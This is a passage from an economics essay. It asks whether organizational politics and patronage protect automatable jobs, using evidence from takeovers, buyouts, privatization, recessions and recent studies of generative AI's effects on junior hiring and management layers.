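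The Jamaica Gleaner describes an assistant at Vanderbilt University who uses AI to take meeting notes and now takes part in the discussion. She says work that once took her hours now takes under five minutes. Her boss, the university's chief information officer, presumably knows what the software can do and has kept her.

The number of managers grew during much of the period in which secretarial jobs were disappearing. Managers often decided which software their employer bought or which jobs it cut, while secretaries rarely did. These trends are what one would expect if control over technology protects jobs, but they could also have occurred because typing and filing were much easier to automate than management.

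### Firemen on diesel locomotives

Some workers have protected their jobs without a manager's help. On a steam locomotive, the fireman tended the fire and kept up the pressure in the boiler. Diesel locomotives have no fire to tend, but in 1937, as American railroads were beginning to buy them, the firemen's union won a national agreement that required a fireman on most of them.

By the end of the 1950s, diesels had replaced nearly all steam locomotives, but the railroads still employed tens of thousands of firemen. In 1959 the railroads demanded the right to remove firemen from freight trains and rail yards. The union replied that a second person in the cab could watch for signals and obstacles and check the engines while the train was moving. A presidential commission largely sided with the railroads in 1962, and the union prepared to strike.

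Congress prevented a national strike in August 1963 by imposing arbitration. That November, when the arrangement had lasted 26 years, the arbitrators allowed the railroads to eliminate about 90% of firemen's posts in freight and yard service, with protection for long-serving employees. Their ruling expired in 1966, and the dispute continued until 1972, when the two sides reached a lasting settlement to phase out most of the remaining posts as people left.

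If the union was right about safety, some of these firemen were doing useful work. The others held political jobs, which survived because their union was a powerful member of the coalition. The railroads kept paying them partly because a strike would have cost more than their wages.

Unlike a manager's protection, the firemen's agreement didn't depend on any one person staying in power, because it was a written contract that covered the whole industry. The union was also defending the people in the jobs, while a vice provost defends his assistant's post only as long as he gets something from it.

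The firemen's protection was also much easier to see. The railroads knew how many firemen they employed and what they cost, and could campaign against the rule in public. A university may not know that it doesn't need a particular assistant, because the vice provost has described the assistant's job as necessary. That job could survive for years without anyone having to defend it openly.

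## How takeovers, competition and recessions remove spare jobs

A job that survives only because someone powerful wants it should disappear when that person loses power, even if no machine can do the work. Researchers can test this by studying takeovers, new competitors and recessions, which can put an employer under pressure within months while the available technology stays much the same. As with an audit of vacancies, they must also measure output, because an employer under pressure may cut people it needs.

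### What managers did when takeovers became harder

In the 1980s, a raider who thought a company's managers were wasting money could borrow enough to buy the company, replace the managers, and sell some of its assets to repay the loan. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed laws that made this much harder. Under these laws, a raider who bought a large stake without the board's approval had to wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets.

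Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used these laws to study what managers do when they have less to fear from takeovers. Each law protected companies incorporated in the state that passed it, wherever their factories were. They could therefore compare two factories in New York, one owned by a company incorporated in Delaware, which passed its law in 1988, and one by a company incorporated in California, which never passed one. Both factories faced the same local economy, but only the Delaware company's managers had gained protection. The full sample had 224,188 yearly observations of factories from 1976 to 1995.

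Managers protected from takeovers paid production workers about 1% more and white-collar workers about 4% more. They closed or sold fewer old plants, but they also built or bought fewer new ones, so their companies stayed about the same size. Productivity and profitability fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the average manager prefers a quiet life to building a bigger company, and would rather not close a plant, confront a union or upset the balance of power among subordinates.

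Head offices were the exception. After a state passed its law, the average administrative office of a protected company grew by roughly a tenth, which Bertrand and Mullainathan describe as the only active empire building they found. This fits Parkinson's account, since the managers employed more people at head office although they had no more factories to run. The extra staff brought no visible benefit to the factories, where productivity was falling.

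The head-office result is less certain than the rest. The data cover only four years (1977, 1982, 1987 and 1992) and don't include the offices' locations, so the researchers couldn't compare neighbouring offices as they had compared neighbouring factories. The estimate also shrinks, and becomes only borderline significant, once they allow for changes in the company's sales. Earlier researchers had disagreed about how much the laws reduced takeovers. One study found that takeover attempts rose 48% less in states that passed them, while another found little effect on takeover frequency.

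### What new owners cut

A private equity buyout puts pressure on a company to cut spare jobs. An investment firm buys an established company, usually with a lot of borrowed money, changes how it is run, and sells it a few years later. The economist Michael Jensen argued that such owners can do without much of the head-office bureaucracy that oversees the rest of the company, because they give managers a large financial stake in the results.

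Frank Lichtenberg and Donald Siegel studied 131 American buyouts from 1983 to 1986. The ratio of nonproduction to production workers fell by 6.5% relative to the industry average, according to *From Wall Street to Work Floor* (Olsson and Tåg, 2023), a survey of research on buyouts. The decline in production workers was too small to distinguish from chance, and their pay rose. But nonproduction workers include engineers and salespeople as well as staff kept to raise a manager's status, and the study can't show which of them left.

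In a second paper from 1990, Lichtenberg and Siegel looked at changes of ownership more generally and found that central offices lost a larger share of their staff than factories did. Many of these changes were mergers, which can make productive jobs surplus because two companies that each needed a payroll department need only one after they merge. The cuts therefore don't necessarily show that new owners were removing an entourage. Buyouts are a cleaner test because the investment firm usually has no payroll department of its own to combine with the target's.

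Private equity owners seem to cut some spending on status. *Private Equity, Layoffs, and Job Polarization* (Olsson and Tåg, 2012) cites a finding that companies owned by private equity firms have 40% fewer private jets than similar public companies.

Buyouts have little effect on total employment. Steven Davis and colleagues compared 3,200 American companies that went through buyouts, with about 150,000 workplaces, to similar companies that did not. Workplaces that the companies already had before the buyout lost 3% of their jobs in two years and 6% in five, relative to the comparison group. The new owners also opened new workplaces, so the overall difference in employment growth was less than 1%, and most of the cuts don't show up in total headcount.

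*The (Heterogeneous) Economic Effects of Private Equity Buyouts* (Davis, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2025), a later study of about 6,000 buyouts, separated companies by their previous owners. Olsson and Tåg's survey reports from an earlier version that employment fell by 13% after buyouts of companies listed on the stock market and rose by 13% after buyouts of privately owned ones. Theory would predict the most spare staff at listed companies, because a shareholder with a tiny stake gains almost nothing by checking whether a vice-president needs three deputies, and can hope that another shareholder will do it. In France, employment at 839 companies grew 18% more after buyouts than at similar companies. Most of this growth came from companies that were already privately owned, often by a family, and that seem to have lacked money more than discipline.

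The 13% fall includes jobs that were not spare, because new owners also close unprofitable sites and hand work to outside suppliers, which removes people who were producing something. Investment firms may also choose listed companies that were about to shrink anyway. But productivity rose after most of the buyouts, so at least some of the companies could manage with fewer people.

### Whether automatable jobs had been waiting for a new owner

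None of these studies shows whether the old managers had been protecting workers from automation. If they had, a change of owner should especially threaten the jobs of workers whose tasks a machine could already do.

Olsson and Tåg examined this with Swedish records that track every resident's jobs over time. They studied 239 buyouts between 2002 and 2008, involving 409 firms. They matched each firm with one that no investor had bought but that was similar in size, age, industry, profitability, past unemployment among its workers and many other traits. They followed everyone who had worked at either firm the year before the buyout, including those who later left, and measured whether each person registered as unemployed for at least one day in a given year.

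On average, buyouts made no difference. Olsson and Tåg then separated workers by how routine their occupation was, using a standard index, and firms by whether output per employee was above or below the median for their industry:

| Workers | Change in unemployment after a buyout |
|---|---|
| Routine jobs, all firms | +14%, borderline |
| Routine jobs, less productive firms | +97% |
| Non-routine jobs, less productive firms | −8%, could be chance |
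| Routine jobs, more productive firms | No detectable change |

For routine workers in the less productive firms, the chance of being unemployed at some point in a year rose by 10.2 percentage points, from about 11% to about 21%. Most of those who lost their jobs found another within a year, but the group's average earnings fell by 13%. Unemployment rose by a similar amount among workers whose jobs could move abroad. The two groups overlap, but the result for routine jobs remains when Olsson and Tåg leave out the second group.

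The comparison firms could have bought the same software and machines in the same years, but they kept their routine workers. The difference was who was in charge. Olsson and Tåg argue that the previous managers had put off automation to avoid a fight with their staff, while the new owners had the incentive and the nerve to automate. In the less productive firms, the stock of intangible assets such as software rose almost 16-fold in four years, and output per employee rose sharply. These figures need some caution because many of the firms that investors bought disappeared from the records as the owners reorganized them.

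This is the best evidence that politics can keep automatable jobs in place until control changes, but it has other possible explanations. The old owners may have wanted the software but been unable to afford it. Olsson and Tåg also could not make a strictly causal claim, since an investor may buy a firm just as its prospects change for unrecorded reasons. And the index of routine work ranks office clerks near the top, so an assistant with nothing to do and a clerk who processes invoices all day might both count as routine. We therefore can't tell from the study whether software took over a job or the new owner abolished it.

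Most of the affected workers were probably more like the clerk. Their employers needed them until a machine could do the work, as with the consultants at Simon's bank.

A German study of the same years found a different pattern. Antoni, Maug and Obernberger (2019), in *Private equity and human capital risk*, compared 2,420 workplaces that went through buyouts with similar workplaces that did not, and followed them for five years:

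| Group | Change in employment, relative to similar workplaces | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | −9.0% | Yes |
| White-collar workers | −11.8% | Yes |
| Managers | −2.7% | No |
| More routine half of jobs | −6.4% | No |
| Less routine half of jobs | −9.8% | Yes |

The new owners reduced administrative staff, especially in the first two years, but Antoni and colleagues found no evidence that the owners removed layers of management. Routine jobs fared no worse than others. Nearly all of the companies with known credit ratings were financially healthy, so bankruptcy can't explain the cuts. The difference between white-collar and other workers over the full five years could be due to chance.

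Antoni and colleagues attribute the contrast with Sweden to the two countries' economies and labour laws. The studies may also conflict less than they seem to. In Sweden, the effect on routine workers was weak across all firms taken together and large only in the less productive ones. Antoni and colleagues lacked financial accounts for most of their companies, which would have made it hard to study less productive firms separately. Even so, one country's result for a subset of its buyouts is limited evidence for a general rule about when employers automate.

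A later Swedish result doesn't fit the political explanation very well. Foreign investors have fewer ties to local managers and unions, so they should find it easier to break old promises. But according to Olsson and Tåg's survey, unemployment rose when Swedish private equity firms bought companies, and not when foreign ones did.

German managers who left after a buyout had much more trouble finding work than other employees. This gives managers a strong reason to defend their posts, as Milgrom's theory of influence activities would predict, and they are better placed than clerks to do so. This might partly explain why the management layers survived.

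### Competition and layers of management

Competitors can put pressure on managers even when no raider threatens them. In *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition*, Maria Guadalupe and Julie Wulf (2010) tracked the reporting lines of large American firms from 1986 to 1999. To study the effects of competition, they used the free trade agreement between the United States and Canada, which took effect in 1989. The agreement exposed some companies to far more new competition than others because high tariffs had protected some American industries, while others had almost no tariffs.

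The more exposed firms removed more levels of management, a change called delayering. They had fewer positions between the chief executive and division heads, and more people reported directly to the chief executive. Since the agreement treated every firm in an industry alike, a firm's own plans to reorganize can't easily explain the difference.

But an organization chart doesn't show whether the missing managers had been useful. Competition may have made quick decisions more valuable, so a manager whose checks on everyone's plans were useful in 1988 may have been causing costly delays by 1992. The study also covers only the top of the hierarchy and doesn't count everyone's staff. A company could remove a group vice-president and let each division head hire another assistant.

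*Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* reports that wages and overhead costs rose after the takeover laws only in industries with little competition. In competitive industries, managers no longer needed to fear raiders, but they still had to keep costs down to compete with rivals. The drop in staff at American banks after deregulation also suggests that competition removes spare jobs.

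### When the patron is a politician

State-owned firms have the backing of politicians outside the organization. In *Politicians and Firms* (1994), Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny model a politician who wants a firm to employ more people than it needs, because those people and their families vote. The firm's managers would rather keep the money than spend it on extra wages. The two sides bargain over spare staff, subsidies and, where they can escape punishment, bribes.

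Suppose a spare job costs a firm 100 a year and brings the minister political benefits worth 50. If the state controls the firm, the minister can order it to keep the worker. The Treasury then receives 100 less in profit, but few voters notice the loss, so the political damage to the minister is only 20 and the job survives. If private owners control the firm, they will keep the worker only if the minister pays them a subsidy of 100. Journalists and the opposition can find a subsidy in the budget, which might raise the political damage to 70. That is more than the 50 the minister gains from the job, so the minister refuses the subsidy and the owners cut the job.

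Privatization doesn't change the worker, the wage or the technology, but it ends the job by making its cost more visible, which makes the job more expensive for the patron to keep. Shleifer and Vishny add that this may fail where corruption is easy, because politicians and managers who can pay each other freely in secret will reach the same deal whoever controls the firm.

Mexico sold hundreds of state firms in the 1980s and early 1990s. In *The Benefits of Privatization* (1999), Rafael La Porta and Florencio López-de-Silanes compared 218 of them with private companies in the same industries. The privatized firms cut about half of both their blue-collar and their white-collar workers, while output rose by more than half. They paid the remaining workers considerably more. La Porta and López-de-Silanes attribute about a third of the gain in profitability to savings on dismissed workers, and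 most of the rest to higher productivity.

A firm that produces more with half its staff very likely had some spare people, and these figures are much larger than any from the buyout studies. Still, Mexico was opening its economy to imports and removing regulations in the same years, and the new owners brought new methods as well as new priorities, so some of the dismissed workers may have been necessary under the old methods. It would also be a mistake to apply the figure of one half to private employers, because ministers don't usually ask them to hire people to win votes.

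Private ownership doesn't always end this kind of politics. Olsson and Tåg's survey describes a study of American private equity firms that had a senior politician, or someone close to one, among their partners, board members or top employees. Employment grew by 1.24% a year at companies these firms bought, compared with 0.33% at other buyouts. The gap was wider in election years and in more corrupt states. The companies also tended to receive government contracts and grants, and the researchers suspected an exchange of favours.

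### Twitter after 2022

Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022 and dismissed about half of its employees within days. In April 2023 he told the BBC that the staff had fallen from just under 8,000 to about 1,500, a cut of roughly 80%. Generative AI did not do the departed employees' work, since the first mass layoff came several weeks before the launch of ChatGPT.

The site kept running, although many engineers had predicted that it would collapse. People who think technology companies are full of useless jobs often cite this as proof. But Twitter was paid mainly for advertising, and in July 2023 Musk said that advertising revenue had dropped by about half. Losing the people who sold advertisements and removed offensive posts may have caused some of that drop. Musk's own posts and policies may also have caused some of it, and they could have driven advertisers away even if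 the company had been fully staffed. The site also had several outages, and the company asked some of the people it had dismissed to come back.

Twitter changed its owner, policies, prices and staff within a few months, so nobody can separate these causes using this one case. It does show that a service can keep running for a long time with far fewer people, and that an owner who owes nothing to the existing coalition can cut jobs quickly. A department head who had spent years building alliances with other executives lost their protection when they left too.

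### Why firms reorganize in bad years

Most organizations don't change owners in any given year, but all of them go through recessions. Two economic models explain why firms might wait for a recession to remove people they don't need.

In *Organizational Dynamics Over the Business Cycle*, Kathryn Koenders and Richard Rogerson (2005) start from the fact that managers have limited time to divide between expanding the organization and making it more efficient. Suppose that reorganizing a department would save 100 and take a manager three months. In a boom, the manager could use those months to bring in new business worth 150, so he sensibly leaves the department alone. In a slump, the new business would be worth only 40, so he reorganizes. The longer the boom, the more inefficiency builds up, and the more jobs are cut when it ends. They used this to explain why American employment recovered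 so slowly after the recessions of 1990–91 and 2001, both of which followed long expansions.

David Berger's *Countercyclical Restructuring and Jobless Recoveries* (2012) gives more weight to differences between workers. In his model, firms keep less productive employees in good times and dismiss them in recessions, so they can then increase output again without hiring many people. Berger argues that American firms became better able to choose whom to dismiss after unions lost power in the 1980s, because union contracts had often restricted that choice.

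In both models, spare people survive without a patron because managers are busy or not very selective, so their jobs are slack more than political jobs. But a patron's protection should follow a similar cycle. A finance director gains little by challenging the vice provost over one assistant when money is plentiful. But once the university has to save 5%, keeping the assistant means cutting a colleague's budget instead. Energy Inc. and New City fit this timing, since both cut their middle managers only once money was short.

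These models are in some tension with the labour hoarding that Dur and van Lent suspected, though employers could easily keep idle workers they expect to need when orders return and dismiss those they never expect to need again.

### Routine jobs and recessions

If firms postpone automation as well as reorganization, jobs that machines can do should disappear mostly in slumps. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu reported this pattern in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, which first appeared in 2012. They found that essentially all of the decline since the 1980s in routine American jobs, such as clerical and machine work, had happened in and around recessions. Routine jobs had come back after recessions in earlier decades, but they did not after those of 1991, 2001 and 2009.

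The technology that replaced clerks and machine operators improved in good years as well as bad ones, but their jobs disappeared faster in recessions than in expansions. A forecaster who expected a fairly smooth decline as the technology improved would have been too pessimistic for most of each expansion and too optimistic when the recession came.

Other economists dispute the explanation. Christopher Foote and Richard Ryan, in *Labor-Market Polarization over the Business Cycle*, pointed out that many middle-skill workers are in construction and manufacturing, which have always suffered badly in recessions. Their jobs might disappear in slumps because people buy fewer houses and cars, regardless of what machines can do. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, studied 71 recessions in 17 developed countries between 1970 and 2011.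 They found that outside the United States, employment had not recovered more slowly after recent recessions than after earlier ones, even in industries with a lot of routine work. If recessions everywhere pushed firms to automate the jobs they had been protecting, slower recoveries should have appeared in other countries too.

*Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (Hershbein and Kahn, 2018) looked more directly at what employers were doing. It used tens of millions of online job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015 to compare American cities that the Great Recession had hit hard with cities that it had hit less. Employers in the worst-hit cities became more likely to ask for education, experience and computer skills. Their requirements were still higher at the end of 2015, after unemployment had fallen, which suggests that they had not raised them only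 because so many qualified people were looking for work. The cities and firms where requirements rose had also invested more in equipment, and the rise was strongest in routine office occupations.

Job advertisements show whom employers hope to hire but not whom they have dismissed or why, so the study provides no direct evidence about protected jobs. It does support the view that a recession can trigger changes that better technology had already made possible. Together with the Swedish buyouts, it is a reason to take delayed automation seriously, though the international evidence weighs against treating it as a general rule.

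### How delay changes a forecast

If organizational politics protects spare jobs until a takeover, competition or a recession forces cuts, knowing which jobs AI can do may give a decent idea of which ones will go, but a very poor idea of when.

Suppose an employer with 1,000 posts stops needing 10 of them each year, but managers protect them all until a recession or a new owner arrives in the eighth year. The employer then cuts 80 posts at once. A forecast of 10 lost jobs a year would have looked wrong for the first seven years, but its total for all eight would be correct.

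The share of politically protected jobs that disappears therefore depends heavily on the length of the forecast. If the chance of a shock is one in eight each year, and a shock removes every protected job, a protected job has a 23% chance of disappearing within two years and a 74% chance within ten. A forecast that ignored politics would tend to overstate the losses among these jobs over two years but might be about right over ten.

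For the same reason, the fact that a job has survived for several years is only weak evidence that it is safe. Suppose a job is equally likely to be permanently safe or to be cut at the next shock. A safe job would certainly last five years, but so would 51% of vulnerable ones, because no shock would have reached them. If the job is still there after five years, the chance that it is vulnerable therefore falls only from 50% to 34%. Surviving a severe recession or a hostile takeover would be much stronger evidence that the job is safe.

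Takeovers reach different companies in different years, so the delays in cutting jobs would mostly average out and national job losses would look fairly smooth. A recession reaches nearly every company at once, so the losses would be more concentrated. The last US recession was the brief pandemic recession of 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, so American employers have not yet been through a recession with generative AI available.

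A shock also doesn't guarantee that spare jobs will be the ones cut, because the people with the most influence may direct the cuts elsewhere. Old City spread its cuts evenly across departments, and new owners in Germany left the layers of management largely alone. An assistant with a strong patron might keep their job through a recession in which several useful lecturers lose theirs.

Some employers rarely face a shock. A monopoly can pass higher costs on to its customers, and if it also faces little threat of takeover, it can keep spare staff for decades. Overhead rose after the takeover laws only where competition was weak, which suggests that this happens. A recession may reduce a monopoly's profits without threatening its survival.

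Governments have no shareholders who could sell to a corporate raider, and they can borrow or raise taxes in a recession. A minister may even want more public jobs then, because voters are losing private ones. Cities and universities that must balance their budgets are under more pressure to cut jobs, as New City was, but a national ministry could keep posts that AI has made unnecessary until an election or a debt crisis forces it to cut them.

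Founder-controlled firms are the hardest to predict. Many founders hold shares with extra votes, so raiders and activist funds cannot remove them, and a founder who likes having a large staff may keep it for as long as they run the company. But a controlling owner can also cut jobs without anyone's permission. Elon Musk laid off many of Twitter's employees within days of buying it, and a founder who no longer wants a large staff could do the same, even without a recession.

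## Which jobs employers have cut and kept since adopting generative AI

In the four years since ChatGPT appeared, young people starting out in office jobs that AI can do have clearly lost ground. Older workers in the same occupations have fared much like other people their age. One would expect roughly this pattern if people with power protect their own jobs, but also if AI does simple work better than difficult work, or if employers have just slowed their hiring.

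### What each side predicts

If politics protects jobs, employers should cut managers and staff functions such as internal reporting less than the share of their work AI can do would suggest. People with little power inside the organization should lose the most jobs. The protection should be strongest where owners have little control and competition is weak.

People who think spare jobs are easy to cut expect surplus managers and their entourages to go as soon as someone with authority reviews them, whether or not AI can do their work. Both predictions differ from a forecast based only on exposure:

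| | Politics protects jobs | Spare jobs are easy to cut | Cuts follow what AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and staff functions | Shrink less than their exposure implies | Shrink more than their exposure implies, if many are surplus | Shrink in line with their exposure |
| Employees with little power | Lose most | Lose no more than others, unless their posts are spare | Lose most if their tasks are the simplest |
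| Firms with weak owners and few competitors | Cut least | Cut late, but many posts at once | Cut as much as other firms that use AI equally |

The political account's prediction about juniors is less clear than the table suggests. Powerful people look after themselves, which leaves juniors exposed. But they also want subordinates, and flunkies tend to be junior. The overworked official in Parkinson's essay asks for two juniors, and the vice provost wants someone at the desk outside his door. If powerful people were successfully protecting their subordinates, many junior office jobs should survive.

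### Young workers in American payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using ratings from Eloundou and colleagues.

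Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 11% after November 2022, while in the other three groups it grew about 10%. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). But total employment at these firms rose about 6%, and total employment in the most exposed group rose about 4%.

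In a smaller set of firms with records back to 2018, the difference between the most and least exposed groups was large only for the youngest workers:

| Age | Employment growth in the most exposed group minus growth in the least exposed (percentage points) | The same, allowing for education |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

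Only the −17.9 estimate is clearly more than chance. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves it, and the remainder is of borderline statistical significance. The reduction is hard to interpret, since something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, or AI may have hurt them because it is good at the kind of work graduates do.

Critics of an earlier version of the study offered other causes for the decline. Fortune reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. But the gap is still 18 points after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and it kept widening long after rates peaked. A more serious problem is that exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early signs, not proof that AI caused the decline.

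They also separated occupations by how people use Claude in them. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly had Claude do the task for them, but did not fall in the same way where users mostly worked on the task with Claude. For workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations where more people worked with Claude in this way. Office politics alone wouldn't produce this pattern, because patrons have no obvious reason to be stronger in occupations where AI is better at helping workers than replacing them. Politics might produce it if managers decide how their staff use AI, much as managers controlled computing in some American cities.

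### Employers that adopted AI and employers that didn't

Comparing occupations can't show whether the employers that hired fewer young people were the ones using AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) studied this in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, using the LinkedIn profiles of about 66 million people at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, and 10,433 firms had done this by March 2025.

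Until the end of 2022, junior employment followed the same path at firms that adopted generative AI as at other firms. Six quarters later, it had fallen by about 9% at adopters relative to other firms, while senior employment had continued on its earlier trend. Junior employment fell because adopters hired fewer juniors. The juniors they already had became less likely to leave and slightly more likely to be promoted.

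The decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, which is very soon for firms to have automated anything. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest, though they couldn't test it, that employers may have stopped hiring for work they expected AI to take over soon. In that case, some of the missing jobs may come back if employers were wrong.

In Denmark, by contrast, workplaces that encouraged chatbots created and cut jobs at the same rate as other workplaces, and the mix of people they hired and lost was no different. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found this by linking a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to monthly employment records up to December 2024. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark too, but the workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not account for the decline. The study also ruled out effects on earnings or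 hours larger than 2%.

Hiring and firing costs are about as low in Denmark as in the United States, so employment law probably doesn't explain the contrast. The definition of adoption might, because an employer that advertises for a specialist likely has bigger plans than one that encourages staff to use a chatbot. American firms also differ from one another. Noahpinion cites research by Kharazian, Simon and Stevens in which firms that adopted more AI tended to hire more people, including at entry level.

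Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, that French employers had reduced permanent hiring of young people more in AI-exposed occupations than in others. Fewer contracts were also ending, and firms that used AI intensively had about the same total employment as other firms. In Sweden, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell 6.5% relative to less exposed occupations at the same employer, according to AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*. An Irish government report quoted by Gizmodo also found that employers had adjusted mainly through hiring rather than by displacing existing workers.

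Canada is the exception. Statistics Canada compared the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026 and found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures. According to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), the hiring rate for people under 30 fell more in jobs with low exposure to AI, from 4% to 3.3%, than in the jobs where AI could most easily replace them, from 3.2% to 3%. The hiring rate in coding-heavy jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% in the boom of 2020 and 2021, and Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, thought firms might have hired too many people then.

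### Why the losses among juniors fit several explanations

Suppose a company has 4,000 office staff, 400 of them aged 22 to 25. Each year it hires 100 people aged 22, and 100 older employees retire. The company then cuts hiring to 80 a year and dismisses nobody. After four years it has 320 employees aged 22 to 25, a fall of 20%, but its total staff has fallen by only 2%. The cut affects young people most because they are the ones who need to be hired. Nobody used power within the company to cause this difference, and AI need not have done anyone's work.

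Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered this explanation. They found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, who enter exposed and less exposed occupations in much the same way. They concluded that firms had cut hiring of young people in exposed jobs by more than a general slowdown would imply. That leaves skill and power as the main possible explanations.

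The skill-based explanation is that trainees do work that can be learned from a textbook, which AI also does well, while experienced staff know things that nobody has written down. The job advertisements that Hosseini and Lichtinger examined fit this explanation. After 2023, adopting firms became less likely to list AI-exposed tasks in advertisements for junior posts, with no similar change for senior ones. But managers usually have a say in these advertisements, and a manager may be quicker to remove report-writing from a trainee's post than from a trusted deputy's.

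Power could also explain the same losses. Employees will lobby to keep their jobs, and colleagues may help them, but someone the company never hired can't lobby and probably doesn't know a vacancy was planned. PwC's global chairman said the firm had dropped a plan to hire 100,000 people, and gave AI as the reason, Gizmodo reports. Dismissing 100,000 accountants and consultants would have been much harder, even if AI could do their work equally well.

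This kind of power protects the person in a job, though, and a job kept for political reasons is protected whoever holds it. If the vice provost's assistant resigns and he still wants one, he will insist on a replacement. Successful patrons would therefore have kept up junior hiring, at least for the posts they cared about. The decline in junior hiring suggests that most managers at these firms either didn't want junior staff for their own sake or lost the argument. It doesn't rule out that a few posts in every hundred had patrons who won, since so few would hardly change the averages.

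Comparing senior staff who hold different amounts of power would be more revealing. An experienced tax specialist who supervises nobody has skill but not much power, while a manager of the same age may have both. If power protects jobs, AI should threaten the specialist more. The senior group in the LinkedIn study can't be used to test this because it combines everyone from associates, the third of seven levels, to top executives. The underlying data record all seven levels, so researchers could examine managers and directors separately.

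### Fewer layers of management

Some large companies have also cut managers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that rank protects people. Amazon is the best-known case. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees he expected AI to reduce the corporate workforce over the next few years. In October, Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts, and its head of human resources, Beth Galetti, mentioned both AI and the need for fewer layers of management. Two days later, Jassy told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". He blamed culture, and said that a company that grows as fast as Amazon had ends up with more people and more layers.

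In January 2026 Amazon cut about 16,000 more corporate jobs, and Galetti again spoke of reducing layers and removing bureaucracy. Together, the two rounds equaled about 9% of Amazon's roughly 350,000 corporate employees.

If Jassy's account is right, some of these managers are the clearest recent example of jobs that an employer cut without needing a machine to replace them. His account fits what he had already told staff about building fiefdoms, and Amazon has the competitors and strong leadership that should make such jobs hard to defend. But Jassy ordered the cuts, and he had good reason to play down AI in front of employees who were worried about it. Engineers also made up nearly 40% of the roughly 4,700 October cuts listed in official filings in four states. Some engineers manage other engineers, but many do not, so "fewer layers" can describe only part of what Amazon did. We also don't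 know whether the managers who left had been useful, as Google's engineers found their own managers to be.

Figures for the whole economy have similar problems. The average American manager now oversees about 12 people. If the average had been 10, a company with 1,200 other employees would have gone from 120 managers to 100. But a few very large teams can raise the average. If nine managers oversee six people each and a tenth oversees 66, the average is also 12, yet nine of the teams are small and might include an entourage. The number of managers can also fall without anyone losing a job, because employers can take away the title and keep the person, as Amazon did with some managers in an earlier reorganization.

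Cutting layers of management is still evidence against the simplest political prediction, that managers as a group are safe. It fits better with the findings on earlier computer systems, where top managers who controlled the technology used it to do without middle managers. On that view, politics still affects who loses their job, because middle managers have power over trainees' jobs but very little over their own.

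Companies' rules about new posts may have the opposite effect. Shopify's chief executive told teams in 2025 to show why AI couldn't do the work before asking for more people, and Duolingo's chief executive announced a similar policy. These rules make managers justify new hires but not existing staff. A department with 12 people but only enough work for eight can keep all 12, while a department of eight that now needs a ninth has to argue for it. Such rules will slow hiring, but could leave the most overstaffed departments untouched for years.

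### When AI is only the stated reason

Neither Jassy's denial nor another company's claim to have replaced people with AI is very good evidence about who does the work now. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) finds that the first redundancies due to AI are mainly in finance and IT, but adds that companies sometimes blame AI for job cuts they made for other reasons.

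An employer can tell the truth or not about AI in either direction:

| | The employer blames AI | The employer gives another reason, or none |
|---|---|---|
| AI took over the work | The chocolate company owner who told Kelly Eden that he would use ChatGPT | A firm that quietly stops replacing trainees after it automates their tasks |
| AI did not take over the work | The cover stories that the French Treasury describes | Amazon's October cuts, by Jassy's account |

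US employers have attributed roughly 200,000 layoffs to AI since mid-2023, according to a figure from The Economist cited by Noahpinion. They lay off or discharge about 1.7 million people in a typical month, so AI accounts for around 0.3% of the total over that period. The count overstates displacement if many companies used AI as an excuse. But it also omits jobs that employers left unfilled, which is where most of the research suggests AI has had its effect.

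A company's announcement is weaker evidence of why it cut jobs than what happens to the work afterward. Suppose a company dismisses 50 people from its reporting department and says that AI has replaced them. If software now produces the same reports and managers still use them, AI did displace those workers. If nobody produces the reports and nobody complains, the jobs were unnecessary and AI was an excuse. If colleagues stay late every evening to write the reports, the company still needed the workers and has shifted their work to others. Payroll records would show 50 lost jobs in all three cases.

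Noahpinion reports, citing anecdotes, that some organizations that thought they could replace software engineers with AI had to hire many of them back, sometimes for more money. Those engineers probably had real work to do. But rehiring isn't conclusive evidence of that in general, since a patron who recovers his budget may also rehire people and would also say that the work requires it.

If many companies are using AI as an excuse to cut jobs, job losses will depend partly on how long people accept that excuse, and won't be a good guide to what happens when the technology improves.

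### Workers who would gladly hand over pointless tasks

Employees seem happy to let AI take the parts of their jobs that they consider pointless. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) collected 620 ratings of 171 computer-based tasks from O\*NET. The raters were 202 American workers, who each rated only tasks they knew well.

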